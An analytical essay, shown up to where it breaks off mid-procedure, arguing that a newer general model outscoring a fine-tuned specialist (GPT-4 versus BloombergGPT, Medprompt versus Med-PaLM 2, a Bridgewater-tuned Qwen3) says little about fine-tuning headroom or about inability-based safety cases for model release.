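# Does a later general model beating a specialist show that fine-tuning adds less?

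## The two questions and the terms they use

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model. Companies and researchers use it to make a general model better in a single field, such as medicine or finance. Often, a newer general model soon does the same work better without field-specific training, and observers conclude that fine-tuning no longer adds much.

The best-known case comes from finance. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) described a language model that the data company Bloomberg had built for financial work. A few months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI, which outscored BloombergGPT on four of the five financial tests for which the paper had both models' scores. People who assess the dangers of AI models sometimes apply this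 result to their own work. They reason that because GPT-4 beat a purpose-built finance model without special training in finance, general models have caught up with whatever fine-tuning can give. If so, a developer who has tested a new model and found it unable to do something dangerous has little reason to fear that a user will fine-tune it to do so.

This reasoning merges two questions: whether a later general model beats an earlier specialist, and whether fine-tuning a given model still improves it. Li and colleagues compared different models. They prompted GPT-4 in several ways but never fine-tuned it on financial data, so their scores don't measure what that training would have added.

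For some decisions, a comparison between models is the right evidence. *ABC Align* (2024) describes how developers at the Australian broadcaster ABC decided against pretraining a model on its archives and chose a lighter method that works with any underlying model. They saw GPT-4's lead over BloombergGPT as partial support for that choice. An organisation in this position wants to know whether a new general model will soon outperform an expensive model of its own, and Li and colleagues' scores are direct evidence on that question.

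A more recent form of the inference appears in OpenAI's reasons for closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. The closure began on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers can start no new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the email in which the company told developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting has become cheaper and faster, and that it sees "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Breunig (2026), in *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness*, attributes the general version of the argument to "model maximalists", who hold that the largest models keep getting better at more things, so there is less need to adjust their weights.

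These are judgements about what customers need at a given price. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers also quotes, thinks that fine-tuning is dying out even though it works, because it costs too much and takes too long compared with the alternatives. A technique can lose most of its customers without becoming less effective. OpenAI itself still trains specialists. According to its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, the company opened its life-sciences model to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026, four months after it began to close the self-serve platform.

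### Base models, specialists and inability arguments

Developers start making a large model with pre-training, in which they feed it enormous amounts of varied data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the product of this stage a "base model". A wider sense is more useful for questions about fine-tuning. In this sense, a base model is the particular trained model from which fine-tuning starts, with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed at one checkpoint, or saved state. It can be a finished commercial product. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a life-sciences model that the company trained further from GPT-5.5, its flagship general model at the time, so GPT-5.5 is the base model.

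Fine-tuning covers any further training that changes the base's weights. Three kinds matter most:

- Continued pretraining repeats the task of pre-training, the prediction of the next word, on a large body of text from one field.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good outputs and penalises bad ones, which requires some means of grading them.

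The example answers can come from a stronger model instead of human experts, a method called distillation. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. It includes instructions and worked examples, and a user can also add documents or software tools without training.

A generalist is a model trained for broad use and tested without further training for the field in question. A specialist is a model for one field, made either by further training a base model or by training from scratch. Wu and colleagues trained BloombergGPT, the example people cite most often for the decline of fine-tuning, from scratch. It has 50 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 569 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a corpus that was about half financial text.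 Because it was not fine-tuned from a base model, there is no base model's score to subtract from its own.

An inability argument holds that a model is safe to release because it cannot do a specified dangerous thing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides that claim into red lines, with evidence for each that the model does not cross it. A red line is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model counts as dangerous in a given field. *Safety Cases* (2024) includes fine-tuning in the definition of the argument by requiring that the model fail the test tasks even after its developers have fine-tuned it to perform them, and that it stay incapable if somebody modifies it later.

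That last requirement matters most for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune. An inability argument for releasing such a model has to cover the versions that other people will later train from it. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If a better general model is already available, the marginal risk of releasing a weaker one may be small, but that does not change what fine-tuning can do to the weaker one.

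### Untuned score, fine-tuned score and headroom

Suppose that a test for one field gives scores from 0 to 100, and let B be a base model.

- P(B) is the best score that B can reach with its weights unchanged, by any choice of prompts and tools.
- F(B) is the best score that B can reach after fine-tuning within a stated budget, with the same freedom over prompts and tools.
- H(B) is the fine-tuning headroom, the difference between them:

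H(B) = F(B) − P(B)

The budget is part of the definition and covers the money, computing power, data and skill available to the fine-tuner. It also includes access to a stronger model's outputs, because distillation can replace a good deal of expert labour. F is different for a hobbyist and a well-funded laboratory starting from the same base, so a claim about headroom has no definite meaning unless it names a budget.

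F(B) is the best reachable score, and a single attempt may fall far short of it. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a general-purpose model from the Llama-3.1-8B family with UltraMedical, a medically fine-tuned relative. UltraMedical scored lower on both tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms. That training recipe failed on these two tests, but a better one might have done well. F(B) can never fall below P(B), because a fine-tuner whose run makes the model worse can go back to the original weights, so headroom is always zero or positive.

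The untuned score must also be a best score. *MedMeta* (2026) tests how well models write the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. It compares Gemma, a general model, with MedGemma, a medical specialist from the same family. When both worked from internal knowledge alone, AI judges rated MedGemma's conclusions higher by an average of 0.403 points. When both received source material, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Using Gemma's score without sources as P(B) would therefore credit fine-tuning with an improvement that source documents can largely supply.

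A measured gain is the improvement that one fine-tuning attempt produced over the same base, as observed by an experimenter. Apart from noise, it is a lower bound on headroom, provided that the untuned base was performing at its best. On Labwork Bench, a private test about laboratory protocols, OpenAI reports 63.2% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and 55.8% for GPT-5.5, a measured gain of 7.4 points. Headroom could be larger, since a different training run might have scored above 63.2%.

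But GPT-5.5 might have scored higher than 55.8% under other conditions. OpenAI trained the specialist not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, so fewer refusals may account for part of the gap. OpenAI also runs GPT-5.5 Pro, which has roughly ten times the computing budget per answer and outscored the specialist on the system card's tests of virology and biological threats. More computation per answer might also have raised GPT-5.5's score on Labwork Bench.

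The point about refusals relates to elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting, tools or light training. Fine-tuning can elicit old abilities and teach new ones, often in the same run, and headroom includes the gains from both. The distinction matters little for an inability argument, because a model that passes the threshold after training removes its refusals has still passed it.

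### What follows when a generalist overtakes a specialist

Let B0 be an old base model and B1 a newer one, and suppose that the specialist is the best fine-tuned version of B0, with the score F(B0). Three claims about these models are easy to confuse:

- Obsolescence: P(B1) > F(B0). The new base, untuned, beats the old specialist.
- Headroom exists: H(B1) > 0. Fine-tuning would still improve the new base.
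- Headroom shrinks: H(B1) < H(B0). Fine-tuning would improve the new base by less than it improved the old one.

By definition, F(B0) equals P(B0) + H(B0). Put that into the statement of obsolescence, move P(B0) to the left, and the result is

P(B1) − P(B0) > H(B0)

The left side of the inequality is the progress from one base model to the next without any fine-tuning, and the right side is the headroom of the old base, H(B0). Obsolescence means only that general progress was larger than what fine-tuning used to add. The headroom of the new model, H(B1), does not appear in the inequality, so the old specialist is equally obsolete whether H(B1) is zero or larger than H(B0).

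The only limit comes from the scale of the test. If the maximum score is 100, H(B1) cannot exceed 100 − P(B1), so a base that scores 97 untuned can gain at most 3 points. Even if fine-tuning produces a large improvement, the test cannot measure it, though a harder test of the same field might.

Obsolescence does settle something else. Since F(B1) is never below P(B1),

F(B1) ≥ P(B1) > F(B0)

and so, for the same budget, the level that fine-tuning can reach has risen. This runs against the comfort that people draw from such cases. If a fine-tuned B0 gave cause for concern, its obsolescence means that a fine-tuned B1 can do better still on the same test.

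A single identity covers the cases without obsolescence too:

F(B1) − F(B0) = [P(B1) − P(B0)] + [H(B1) − H(B0)]

The fine-tuned level falls from one base model to the next only if headroom shrinks by more than the untuned score rises. So even if headroom is shrinking, fine-tuned models could be getting either more or less capable.

Real comparisons usually establish less than the formal statement. The specialist on a leaderboard is one team's attempt, and its score may be well below F(B0), so a better fine-tune of the old base might still beat the generalist. BloombergGPT was trained from scratch, so it has no B0.

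### Four cases with the same threshold

Suppose the capability threshold is 80. The old base scores 40 untuned and 60 after the best fine-tuning within the budget. Its headroom is therefore 20, and even its fine-tuned version is well below the threshold. The table gives four possibilities for the new base.

| P(B1), untuned | F(B1), fine-tuned | H(B1), headroom | Old specialist obsolete? | Headroom smaller than 20? | Fine-tuned model reaches 80? |
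|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 74 | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 70 | 95 | 25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 55 | 65 | 10 | No | Yes | No |
| 55 | 80 | 25 | No | No | Yes |

Suppose an evaluator has measured 70 for the new base model and knows the old base model's scores before and after fine-tuning. The specialist, at 60, is obsolete, and the new model is 10 points below the threshold of 80. The evaluator can't tell from these scores whether fine-tuning would take the new model to 74, where the inability argument holds, or to 95, where it fails as soon as someone competent fine-tunes the model. The only way to find out is to try fine-tuning the new base.

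If the new base scores 55 untuned, the old specialist keeps its lead, and the evaluator still doesn't know how much fine-tuning would add to the new base. It may raise the score to 65, which is harmless by this standard, or to exactly 80.

In these four rows the threshold is crossed only where headroom has grown, but that is an accident of the numbers. Suppose the new base scores 70 and fine-tuning brings it to 82. Headroom has shrunk from 20 to 12, just as the optimist expected, and the model is over the line. To stay below a threshold T, a base needs

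H(B1) < T − P(B1)

The right-hand side was 40 for the old base, twice its headroom. For a new base with an untuned score of 70, the right-hand side is 10. Each point of general progress lowers the maximum headroom at which an inability argument works by one point, so the argument keeps working only if headroom shrinks fast enough to stay within that limit.

### The best case for the inference

There is still a respectable argument for the inference. A generalist that beats a specialist in the specialist's field has probably learned a good deal about that field in pre-training. Fine-tuning on the field's textbooks and articles would then repeat much of what the model has already learned, so the headroom for fine-tuning should be small.

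Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come close to this argument in *ELBench*, their paper on education. They tested seven general models and two specialists, InnoSpark-235B and a safety-trained variant, which their developers had made by further training a large general base. The specialists scored 87.5 and 87.3 on practical teaching tasks, which put them mid-table, and the best model scored 94.6. They came last on the harder module about educational judgement. General models had caught up with them within months, through ordinary version updates. Jiang and colleagues write that where much of a field's teaching content is public and already in the training data, a stronger general base "may absorb most of what specialization was meant to add". They leave open whether a separately trained education model keeps an advantage over the next general base.

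This hypothesis is reasonable, and in the notation it is about H(B1). The scores that prompted it are values of P for seven general models and one score each for two specialists. Jiang and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the general models on educational data or report a score for InnoSpark's base model. Their results would be the same whether the new models had nothing to gain from such training or 10 points to gain.

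A generalist may win for other reasons, which have different implications for headroom. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 and ChatGPT may have beaten BloombergGPT because they are larger. A model that wins because of its size may have been trained on no more financial text than its rival, and financial training could still improve it a lot. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports that 24 general models averaged 37.3% on questions about real experiments, against 25.0% for four science specialists, but cautions that the comparison does not separate the effect of specialisation from differences in scale, training or inference settings.

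Education may also be a special case because good educational judgement has no agreed answer to train towards. Jiang and colleagues argue that specialisation has produced the most lasting gains where a right answer is easy to check, as in competition mathematics, code or clinical diagnosis, because training then has a clear target. If the lack of such a target is why InnoSpark gained little, its example doesn't apply to a dangerous task whose success a computer can verify, such as breaking into a test server.

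The argument also assumes that pre-training has covered the field. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tests the effect of mixing specialist data into pre-training before fine-tuning, using text from chemistry, music and mathematics. The early exposure helped most where ordinary training text contained little of the field. On material far from normal web text, a 1-billion-parameter model with specialist data in its pre-training outperformed a 3-billion-parameter model with standard pre-training. Coverage evidently varies a great deal between fields, and the fields that concern an evaluator may be poorly covered because, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers can deliberately remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. A generalist's success in finance or teaching, which the web covers well, is weak evidence about fields that pre-training covers poorly.

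The same experiments count against a simple picture in which pre-training uses up a fixed stock of possible improvement. After fine-tuning, models that had trained on the specialist data early still did better in the field than models that had not. Whether early training raises the untuned score by more than the fine-tuned score, so that headroom shrinks, has to be measured. That takes four numbers: the untuned and fine-tuned scores of both the old base and the new one, on the same test and with the same budget. A leaderboard on which a generalist has passed a specialist gives the new base's untuned score and, at best, one attempt at the old base's fine-tuned score. It does not give the new base's fine-tuned score, F(B1), which an inability argument for the new model depends on.

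## Judging cases where a general model overtook a specialist

When a general model outscores a specialist, the two usually differ in much more than field-specific training. One may be larger or better prompted, and their scores may come from different versions of the test. Four questions help to show what such a case can prove about fine-tuning:

1. Did the specialist start from a base model? If its developers trained it from scratch, there is no untuned score to compare it with.
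2. Did anyone test that base model on the same tasks, with its weights unchanged and with equal care over the prompts? Without that score, nobody can tell how much of the specialist's result came from its extra training.
3. What else differed? Size, computing power, release date, prompts, the number of attempts per question and the test questions themselves can all move a score by several points.
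4. Which tasks did the comparison leave out? Companies often build specialists for private tasks that outsiders cannot run.

Good answers to all four give the specialist's measured gain, though not the newer general model's fine-tuned score.

### BloombergGPT was not fine-tuned from BLOOM

Wu and colleagues trained BloombergGPT from scratch, though it is often described as a fine-tuned version of BLOOM, an open general model with 176 billion parameters. They borrowed BLOOM's design and software, but they set BloombergGPT's 50.6 billion parameters to random numbers before training and built a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The Decoder's news report *BloombergGPT is a GPT-3 level language model for the financial industry* says Bloomberg's team used BLOOM "as its base architecture", which is easy to misread as fine-tuning. An architecture is the design of a network, such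 as the number of layers and how they connect, and two models can share one without sharing any weights.

BloombergGPT therefore fails the first question, and its fine-tuning headroom is undefined. Someone could use BloombergGPT itself as a base model and fine-tune it, but neither Bloomberg's paper nor the later comparison with GPT-4 includes that experiment.

A model trained from scratch has no untuned score. The nearest substitute would be the score of a model of the same size, given the same amount of training but only on general text. Wu and colleagues did not train such a model for BloombergGPT. They compared it with three existing general models on five public financial tests. BloombergGPT averaged 62.51, against 51.90 for GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), 53.01 for OPT-66B and 54.35 for BLOOM-176B.

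None of the three general models matches BloombergGPT in everything except financial text. OPT-66B is the closest in size, but it was trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with 569 billion for BloombergGPT. BLOOM used 2.24 times as much computing power as BloombergGPT, but only about a third of its text was English. So even BloombergGPT's original lead, in March 2023, reflects other differences in training as well as the effect of financial text.

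### GPT-4 against BloombergGPT, task by task

Li and colleagues ran the July 2023 version of GPT-4 on eight financial datasets and copied BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper for the five that the paper covered. They also included small models trained for each task. The table shows GPT-4's best result across their prompts. The two question-answering tests, ConvFinQA and FinQA, are scored by accuracy, and the rest by F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses.

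| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank (sentiment of news) | 51 | 86 | 84 (FinBERT) |
| FiQA (sentiment towards a target) | 75.07 | 88.11 | 87.09 (RoBERTa-large) |
| Headlines about gold | 82.20 | 86.00 | 95.36 (BERT) |
| ConvFinQA (linked questions on earnings reports) | 43.41 | 76.48 | 61.24 (FinQANet) |
| Entity recognition (names in loan agreements) | 60.82 | 56.71 | 82.70 (CRF) |
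| TweetFinSent (sentiment of tweets) | no score | 72.12 | 71.96 (RoBERTa-Twitter) |
| REFinD (relations between entities) | no score | 46.87 | 56.30 (LUKE-base) |
| FinQA (single questions on earnings reports) | no score | 78.03 | 68.90 (FinQANet) |

Differences in test conditions matter more for some rows than for others. In the headlines test, a model judges whether a headline carries certain tags, such as "price up". Wu and colleagues used nine tags, while Li and colleagues used a later release of the data with six, so GPT-4's 3.8-point lead compares scores on different sets of questions. On FiQA, Li and colleagues made their own split of the data, with 223 test items, so the two models were again tested on different samples.

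On ConvFinQA, by contrast, the conditions favoured the specialist, BloombergGPT, but GPT-4 still won by 33 points. Wu and colleagues gave BloombergGPT the correct answers to earlier questions in the conversation, while Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 its own earlier answers, including any mistakes.

BloombergGPT's only win, on entity recognition, is weak evidence that financial training helps. The test has 98 samples, and GPT-NeoX, a general model less than half BloombergGPT's size, scored 60.98, slightly higher than BloombergGPT.

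Prompting may have held BloombergGPT back too. To treat their four models equally, Wu and colleagues gave each one a few solved examples, with no description of the task and no request for step-by-step reasoning. On Financial PhraseBank, all four scored between 45 and 51. ChatGPT scored 78 on the same task without seeing any examples. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT and GPT-4 with human feedback, which teaches a model to follow instructions, whereas BloombergGPT had learned only to predict the next word. Some of GPT-4's lead in sentiment analysis may come from that general training rather than from knowledge of finance.

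GPT-4 also became public in March 2023, the same month as Bloomberg's paper, so the two models were closer in time than the usual account suggests. BloombergGPT beat ChatGPT, OpenAI's earlier and weaker model, on two of the five tests, by 82.20 to 74.84 on headlines and 60.82 to 51.52 on entity recognition.

The last column of the table is the best evidence in the paper about training for a task. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model that Google published in 2018, beat GPT-4 by more than nine points on the headlines test. LUKE-base, another small fine-tuned model, beat GPT-4 by a similar margin at extracting relations. The small models came within about two points of GPT-4 on the three sentiment tests and lost clearly only on the two tests that require arithmetic over financial tables. Anyone who used BERT to represent specialists would have concluded from the headlines test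 that specialists were still ahead.

The entity recognition winner, the CRF (conditional random field), is a statistical method much simpler than a language model. It scored 82.70 after training on financial agreements like those in the test and 17.20 after training on a general dataset. It was not fine-tuned from an existing model, so it has no headroom in the sense used here, but the 65-point difference shows how much suitable training examples can raise a score. None of these results shows whether GPT-4 would have outscored BERT if it had been trained on the same examples.

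The comparison with GPT-4 covers 5 of the 17 financial tests that Wu and colleagues list, because the other 12 are internal to Bloomberg and outsiders can't run GPT-4 on them. Wu and colleagues regard the internal tests as closest to the work they built BloombergGPT for, and its largest leads over its original rivals were on those tests. On five internal sentiment tests it averaged 62.47, while the best of the three general models averaged 35.76. In a further exercise on the internal data, models had to name the stock ticker of each company in a text, and BloombergGPT averaged 64.83 to OPT-66B's 58.79.

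Those leads also need some caution. On the internal test of company news, the three general models scored between 14 and 21 when choosing among positive, negative and neutral, which is worse than random guessing. They probably misinterpreted the task, and a sentence of explanation might have helped a lot. GPT-4 might also have won many of the internal tests, but nobody outside Bloomberg can tell from the published scores.

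### The moral that people drew

Ethan Mollick, a business school professor with a large following for his writing on AI, gave the best-known version of the wider lesson in a LinkedIn post. He wrote that GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT "on almost all finance tasks" and presented this as typical, saying that the best general models outperform specialists even in their own fields. He added that a company's proprietary data might be less useful than the company thinks.

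The first of these claims is too broad. GPT-4 won four of the five tests that have scores for both it and Bloomberg's model, but those five are fewer than a third of the tests in Bloomberg's own list. The claim also conflicts with the paper that the comparison comes from, in which small specialist models beat GPT-4 on headlines, entity recognition and relation extraction. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that in 2023 a mid-sized language model that a company trained from scratch was likely to score below the best general model on common public tests.

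BloombergGPT is also a weak test of the value of proprietary data. Sanchit Garg points out in a reply to Mollick's post that Bloomberg's own writing made up only 0.7% of the training data. Garg goes too far in calling the rest generally available, since Wu and colleagues say that some of it must be bought and some is private. Still, about 82% of the financial text came from web pages. The case shows that a lot of financial web text did not make up for GPT-4's other advantages, but it is much weaker evidence about the value of a small set of expert judgements that no general model has seen.

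Mollick's post doesn't mention fine-tuning, but readers soon applied it to that question. Klinger (2024), in *BloombergGPT, Fine Tuning & Moat building*, quotes a shorter version of the post while warning charities in international development against fine-tuning their own models for the wrong reasons. Klinger suspects that some want a proprietary model mainly to look like more than a thin layer over someone else's product, and urges them not to spend donors' money on "another BloombergGPT". This is sensible budget advice, and Klinger concedes that there are good reasons to fine-tune, such as a language that general models handle badly. But BloombergGPT was trained from scratch on hundreds of billions of tokens. Fine-tuning an existing open model is a much smaller job, and the fact that a general model outperformed BloombergGPT is no evidence about how well fine-tuning works.

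The view that fine-tuning adds little has persisted without the example. In *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones*, Miessler (2026) writes of never having believed in fine-tuning. (SOTA stands for "state of the art".) Miessler argues that apparently narrow jobs, such as labelling emails or searching a network for threats, draw on broad experience, so a capable general model will do them better than a small narrow one. That is a plausible reason to expect small specialists to become obsolete, but it doesn't apply to a fine-tuned version of a capable general model, because that model can keep most of its breadth while also learning from the field's examples.

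### Med-PaLM 2 had a base, but the comparison changed it

A medical case passes the first question. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes Med-PaLM 2, which Google fine-tuned from its general model PaLM 2. The training data included 10,178 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 182,822 from Indian medical entrance exams. The best MedQA score, 86.5%, came from a version that Google fine-tuned on MedQA alone.

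Later in 2023, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, reported 90.2% for GPT-4 without any fine-tuning. They used a prompting method that they call Medprompt, which works as follows:

1. GPT-4 answers each question in the training set and writes out its reasoning. The method keeps only the questions that it answers correctly.
2. For each new test question, a search finds the five most similar questions in this collection and puts them in the prompt, together with GPT-4's reasoning.
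3. GPT-4 answers the test question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

The result is a real win for a generalist over a fine-tuned specialist. But the comparison changes the base model (GPT-4 for PaLM 2) and the prompting method along with the fine-tuning. The scores on MedQA show how much depends on the prompt and on the version of each model:

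| Model and prompting | MedQA score, % |
|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2, five fixed examples | 79.7 |
| GPT-4, five fixed examples | 81.4 |
| Med-PaLM 2, majority vote over 11 reasoned answers | 83.7 |
| Med-PaLM 2, ensemble refinement | 85.4 |
| GPT-4-base, five fixed examples | 86.1 |
| Med-PaLM 2 variant tuned only on MedQA, best prompting | 86.5 |
| GPT-4, Medprompt | 90.2 |

Ensemble refinement is Google's prompting method. The model writes 11 answers, then uses all of them to write 33 revised ones, and a vote among the revised answers decides the final one. This takes 44 answers per question, compared with five for Medprompt. GPT-4-base is the version of GPT-4 from before OpenAI trained it to behave as an assistant, and it scored higher on this test than the commercial version.

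With five fixed examples each, GPT-4 led Med-PaLM 2 by 1.7 points. Using its best prompting and best variant of Med-PaLM 2, Google then beat GPT-4's five-example result by 5.1 points. Medprompt later put GPT-4 ahead by 3.7 points. Singhal and colleagues date the announcement of Med-PaLM 2 to 14 March 2023 and the first GPT-4 results to 20 March. So most of the changes in the lead came from better prompting of existing models, without a new generation of general models.

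Singhal and colleagues give no score for untuned PaLM 2. They compare Med-PaLM 2 with Flan-PaLM, which Google built on the previous PaLM, and with two versions of GPT-4. They report an improvement of more than 19 points over the first Med-PaLM and credit it to a better base model, medical fine-tuning and new prompting together, so that total doesn't show how much fine-tuning contributed. In the notation introduced earlier, F(PaLM 2) is at least 86.5 and P(GPT-4) is at least 90.2, while P(PaLM 2) and F(GPT-4) are unknown.

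Medprompt involves no fine-tuning, but it still needs medical data. Its examples come from the labelled training questions that accompany the test, the same kind of material that Google used for fine-tuning. Nori and colleagues rightly say that no clinician had to write the prompts. In their tests, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with examples that used its own reasoning and 83.8% with examples that used the reasoning clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2. But a field with few solved questions would offer much less material for the prompts.

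An estimate of headroom depends on how well the untuned model was prompted. With five fixed examples, GPT-4 scored 81.4%, almost nine points below its score with Medprompt. If a tester had started from that 81.4% and fine-tuned GPT-4 to 88%, the apparent gain would be 6.6 points. But untuned GPT-4 scores higher than 88% with Medprompt, so the training run would not have shown any headroom.

The comparison also leaves out much of what Google built Med-PaLM 2 to do. In a study by Singhal and colleagues, physicians compared written answers to 1,066 consumer health questions and preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria. Nori and colleagues tested Medprompt only on multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4's lead varied even on those. It led by 0.2 points, or one question, on PubMedQA, a set of 500 questions about research abstracts, and the two models tied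 at 95.2% on professional medicine.

Nori and colleagues still call fine-tuning an important avenue for research and suggest that it may work well combined with better prompts, but their experiments don't test that combination.

### A fine-tuned Qwen3 that beat the frontier models

In June 2026, researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater published the opposite result. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes how they fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open-weight general model, to sort financial documents as Bridgewater's own investors would. Thinking Machines has an interest in the outcome because it sells Tinker, the training service they used.

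The six tasks include deciding whether an article matters to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals a change in interest rates, and where the boilerplate in an email begins. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy with a prompt that just stated the task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and reframed some of the questions. In one case, they replaced a choice between relevant and irrelevant with three labels, so that an article could be relevant but uninteresting. These changes raised the models' accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best reached 78.2%. Automatic tools for improving prompts brought no further gain. The fine-tuned Qwen3 scored 84.66% (84.7% in the headline figures).

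This comparison sets a fine-tuned Qwen3 against untuned versions of other models. On its own, it is no better as evidence of how much fine-tuning can add than GPT-4 outperforming BloombergGPT. Fine-tuning may have improved Qwen3 a great deal, or Qwen3 may have been unusually good at these tasks from the start. We can't tell which without Qwen3's untuned score.

Thinking Machines reports a score of 44.8% for the untuned Qwen3, so fine-tuning appears to have added almost 40 points. But the post doesn't specify which prompt the untuned model received. Its score is close to the 50% that the frontier models got with the bare task description, and expert prompts raised their scores by about 25 points. If Qwen3 was also given a bare prompt, and an expert prompt would have helped it as much, its untuned score with that prompt would be around 70% and the gain from fine-tuning about 15 points.

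If the untuned Qwen3, even with the best prompts, could not have beaten the best frontier model in the study, then it would have scored at most 78.2%, and fine-tuning added at least about 6.5 points. That assumption is reasonable for an open model compared with the leading commercial ones, but testing the untuned Qwen3 with the experts' prompts would have made it unnecessary.

The training details show how easily the result could have gone the other way. A standard reinforcement learning method called GRPO brought Qwen3 to 73.48%, which is below the best frontier model. Bridgewater's team then changed the recipe in several ways and measured what happened when they removed one change at a time:

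- Without alternating the tasks batch by batch, accuracy was 72.18%.
- Without distillation, in which the model learns partly from a "teacher" copy, it was 72.39%.
- Without a modified loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce), it was 74.56%.
- Without regularly replacing the teacher with the best version so far, it was 81.55%.

Leaving out any one of the first three would have put the specialist behind the best frontier model. A team with less skill or patience might have published the opposite finding, that a general model with good prompts beats a fine-tuned one. The data also mattered, since models trained on labels from non-expert vendors did poorly. The researchers then found that many of those labels were wrong, and sent the disputed examples to their own experts before training again.

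In this test, the right answer is whatever Bridgewater's investors think it is. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the firm's own version of the post, credits "proprietary investor-taste labels, not merely public financial text". A general model can learn those preferences only from a prompt, and the investors themselves struggled to put them into words. The test is therefore close to the best possible case for fine-tuning, and it answers Mollick's doubt about proprietary data better than BloombergGPT could. It is weaker evidence about tasks where everyone agrees on what counts as success.

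A later result from the same firm helps answer that objection. Bridgewater (2026) fine-tuned a model called ReViSQL-K2.6 to turn questions into database queries, a task whose answers people can check. It outscored GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 on an expert-verified version of BIRD, a standard test of this skill. The researchers say errors in the usual training data held back earlier attempts. But like the document-sorting study, this one compares a tuned model with untuned rivals, so neither shows how the frontier models would score if they were fine-tuned too.

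In the June study, GPT 5.4 was only marginally more accurate than GPT 5.2 and cost 43% more. The researchers took this as a sign that newer models were not improving quickly at these tasks, but two neighbouring versions of one company's model are weak evidence of a trend. A later general model may well pass the 84.7% scored by Bridgewater's specialist. That would make the specialist obsolete, but it would not change how much fine-tuning added to Qwen3 in June 2026.

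### When obsolescence is the right evidence

A company deciding whether to build a specialist can, like the Australian broadcaster ABC, rely on comparisons between models if it gives the general model good prompts and tests the models on its own tasks. Building the specialist makes sense only if its lead over the best general model available to rent is large enough, and lasts long enough, to repay the cost.

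BloombergGPT's final training run took about 53 days on 512 graphics processors, yet a general model that became public in the same month did better on most of the shared tests. A company weighing a similar project should expect its lead on common tasks to be brief, if it gets one at all. Li and colleagues recommended general models for the simpler financial tasks, but found that training a smaller model was still the leading option for work such as extracting entities and relations.

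Klinger's team sets a good example for this decision. It builds the thinnest possible layer on top of a frontier model and treats the results as the benchmark that any custom model must beat. Bridgewater did much the same. It worked on prompts first and trained a model only after they fell short of the 80% its investors required. The fine-tuned Qwen3 improved accuracy and also cut the cost of each task by a factor of 13.8. A specialist can still be worth using for its price after a general model has passed it on accuracy, although Klinger notes that general models tend to get cheaper too.

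If a new general model already beats the old specialist at a worrying task, safety evaluators can use that result to decide which model to examine first. Anyone able to fine-tune either the new model or the specialist's base model has good reason to start from the new one, so an evaluation team with resources for only one serious fine-tuning run should use the new model.

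## Measuring what fine-tuning adds to one fixed base

To measure how much fine-tuning added, a team must test the same model with and without fine-tuning, and test both versions fairly. Testing only the tuned model shows just how well that model does.

Let p be the score that the team observes for the untuned model, and f the score that it observes after fine-tuning. The measured gain is G = f − p. Leaving noise aside, p can't exceed P(B), the model's best untuned score, and f can't exceed F(B), its best score after fine-tuning. The measured gain therefore differs from headroom by two errors with opposite effects:

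G − H(B) = [P(B) − p] − [F(B) − f]

The points a team loses by prompting the untuned model badly (the first bracket) inflate the measured gain, and the points it loses by training badly (the second) reduce it. A team that loses 6 points through poor prompts and 4 through a weak training run will report a gain 2 points larger than the true headroom. The measured gain is a safe lower bound on headroom only when the first bracket is zero.

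The tuned score f is also a lower bound on F(B), however badly the team prompted the untuned model. If f is above a danger threshold, we can conclude without the untuned score that fine-tuning can take the model past it. The untuned score matters for claims about how much fine-tuning adds.

### The procedure and its usual errors

1. Fix the checkpoint. The team should save the weights, or use a dated version of a commercial model. If the developer updates the model between the two tests, the update will usually make fine-tuning look better than it was. The type of checkpoint matters too. A raw pre-trained model often fails to answer in the requested form, and almost any training on questions and answers will cure that. Starting from the raw version when an instruction-trained one is available inflates the gain.

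2. Find the untuned model's own best prompt, tools and sampling method. Neglect at this step lowers p and inflates the gain. If the tuned model gets 16 attempts and a majority vote, the untuned model needs them as well. The tuned model should also have its own best prompt, because a prompt that suits only the untuned version makes the gain look too small.

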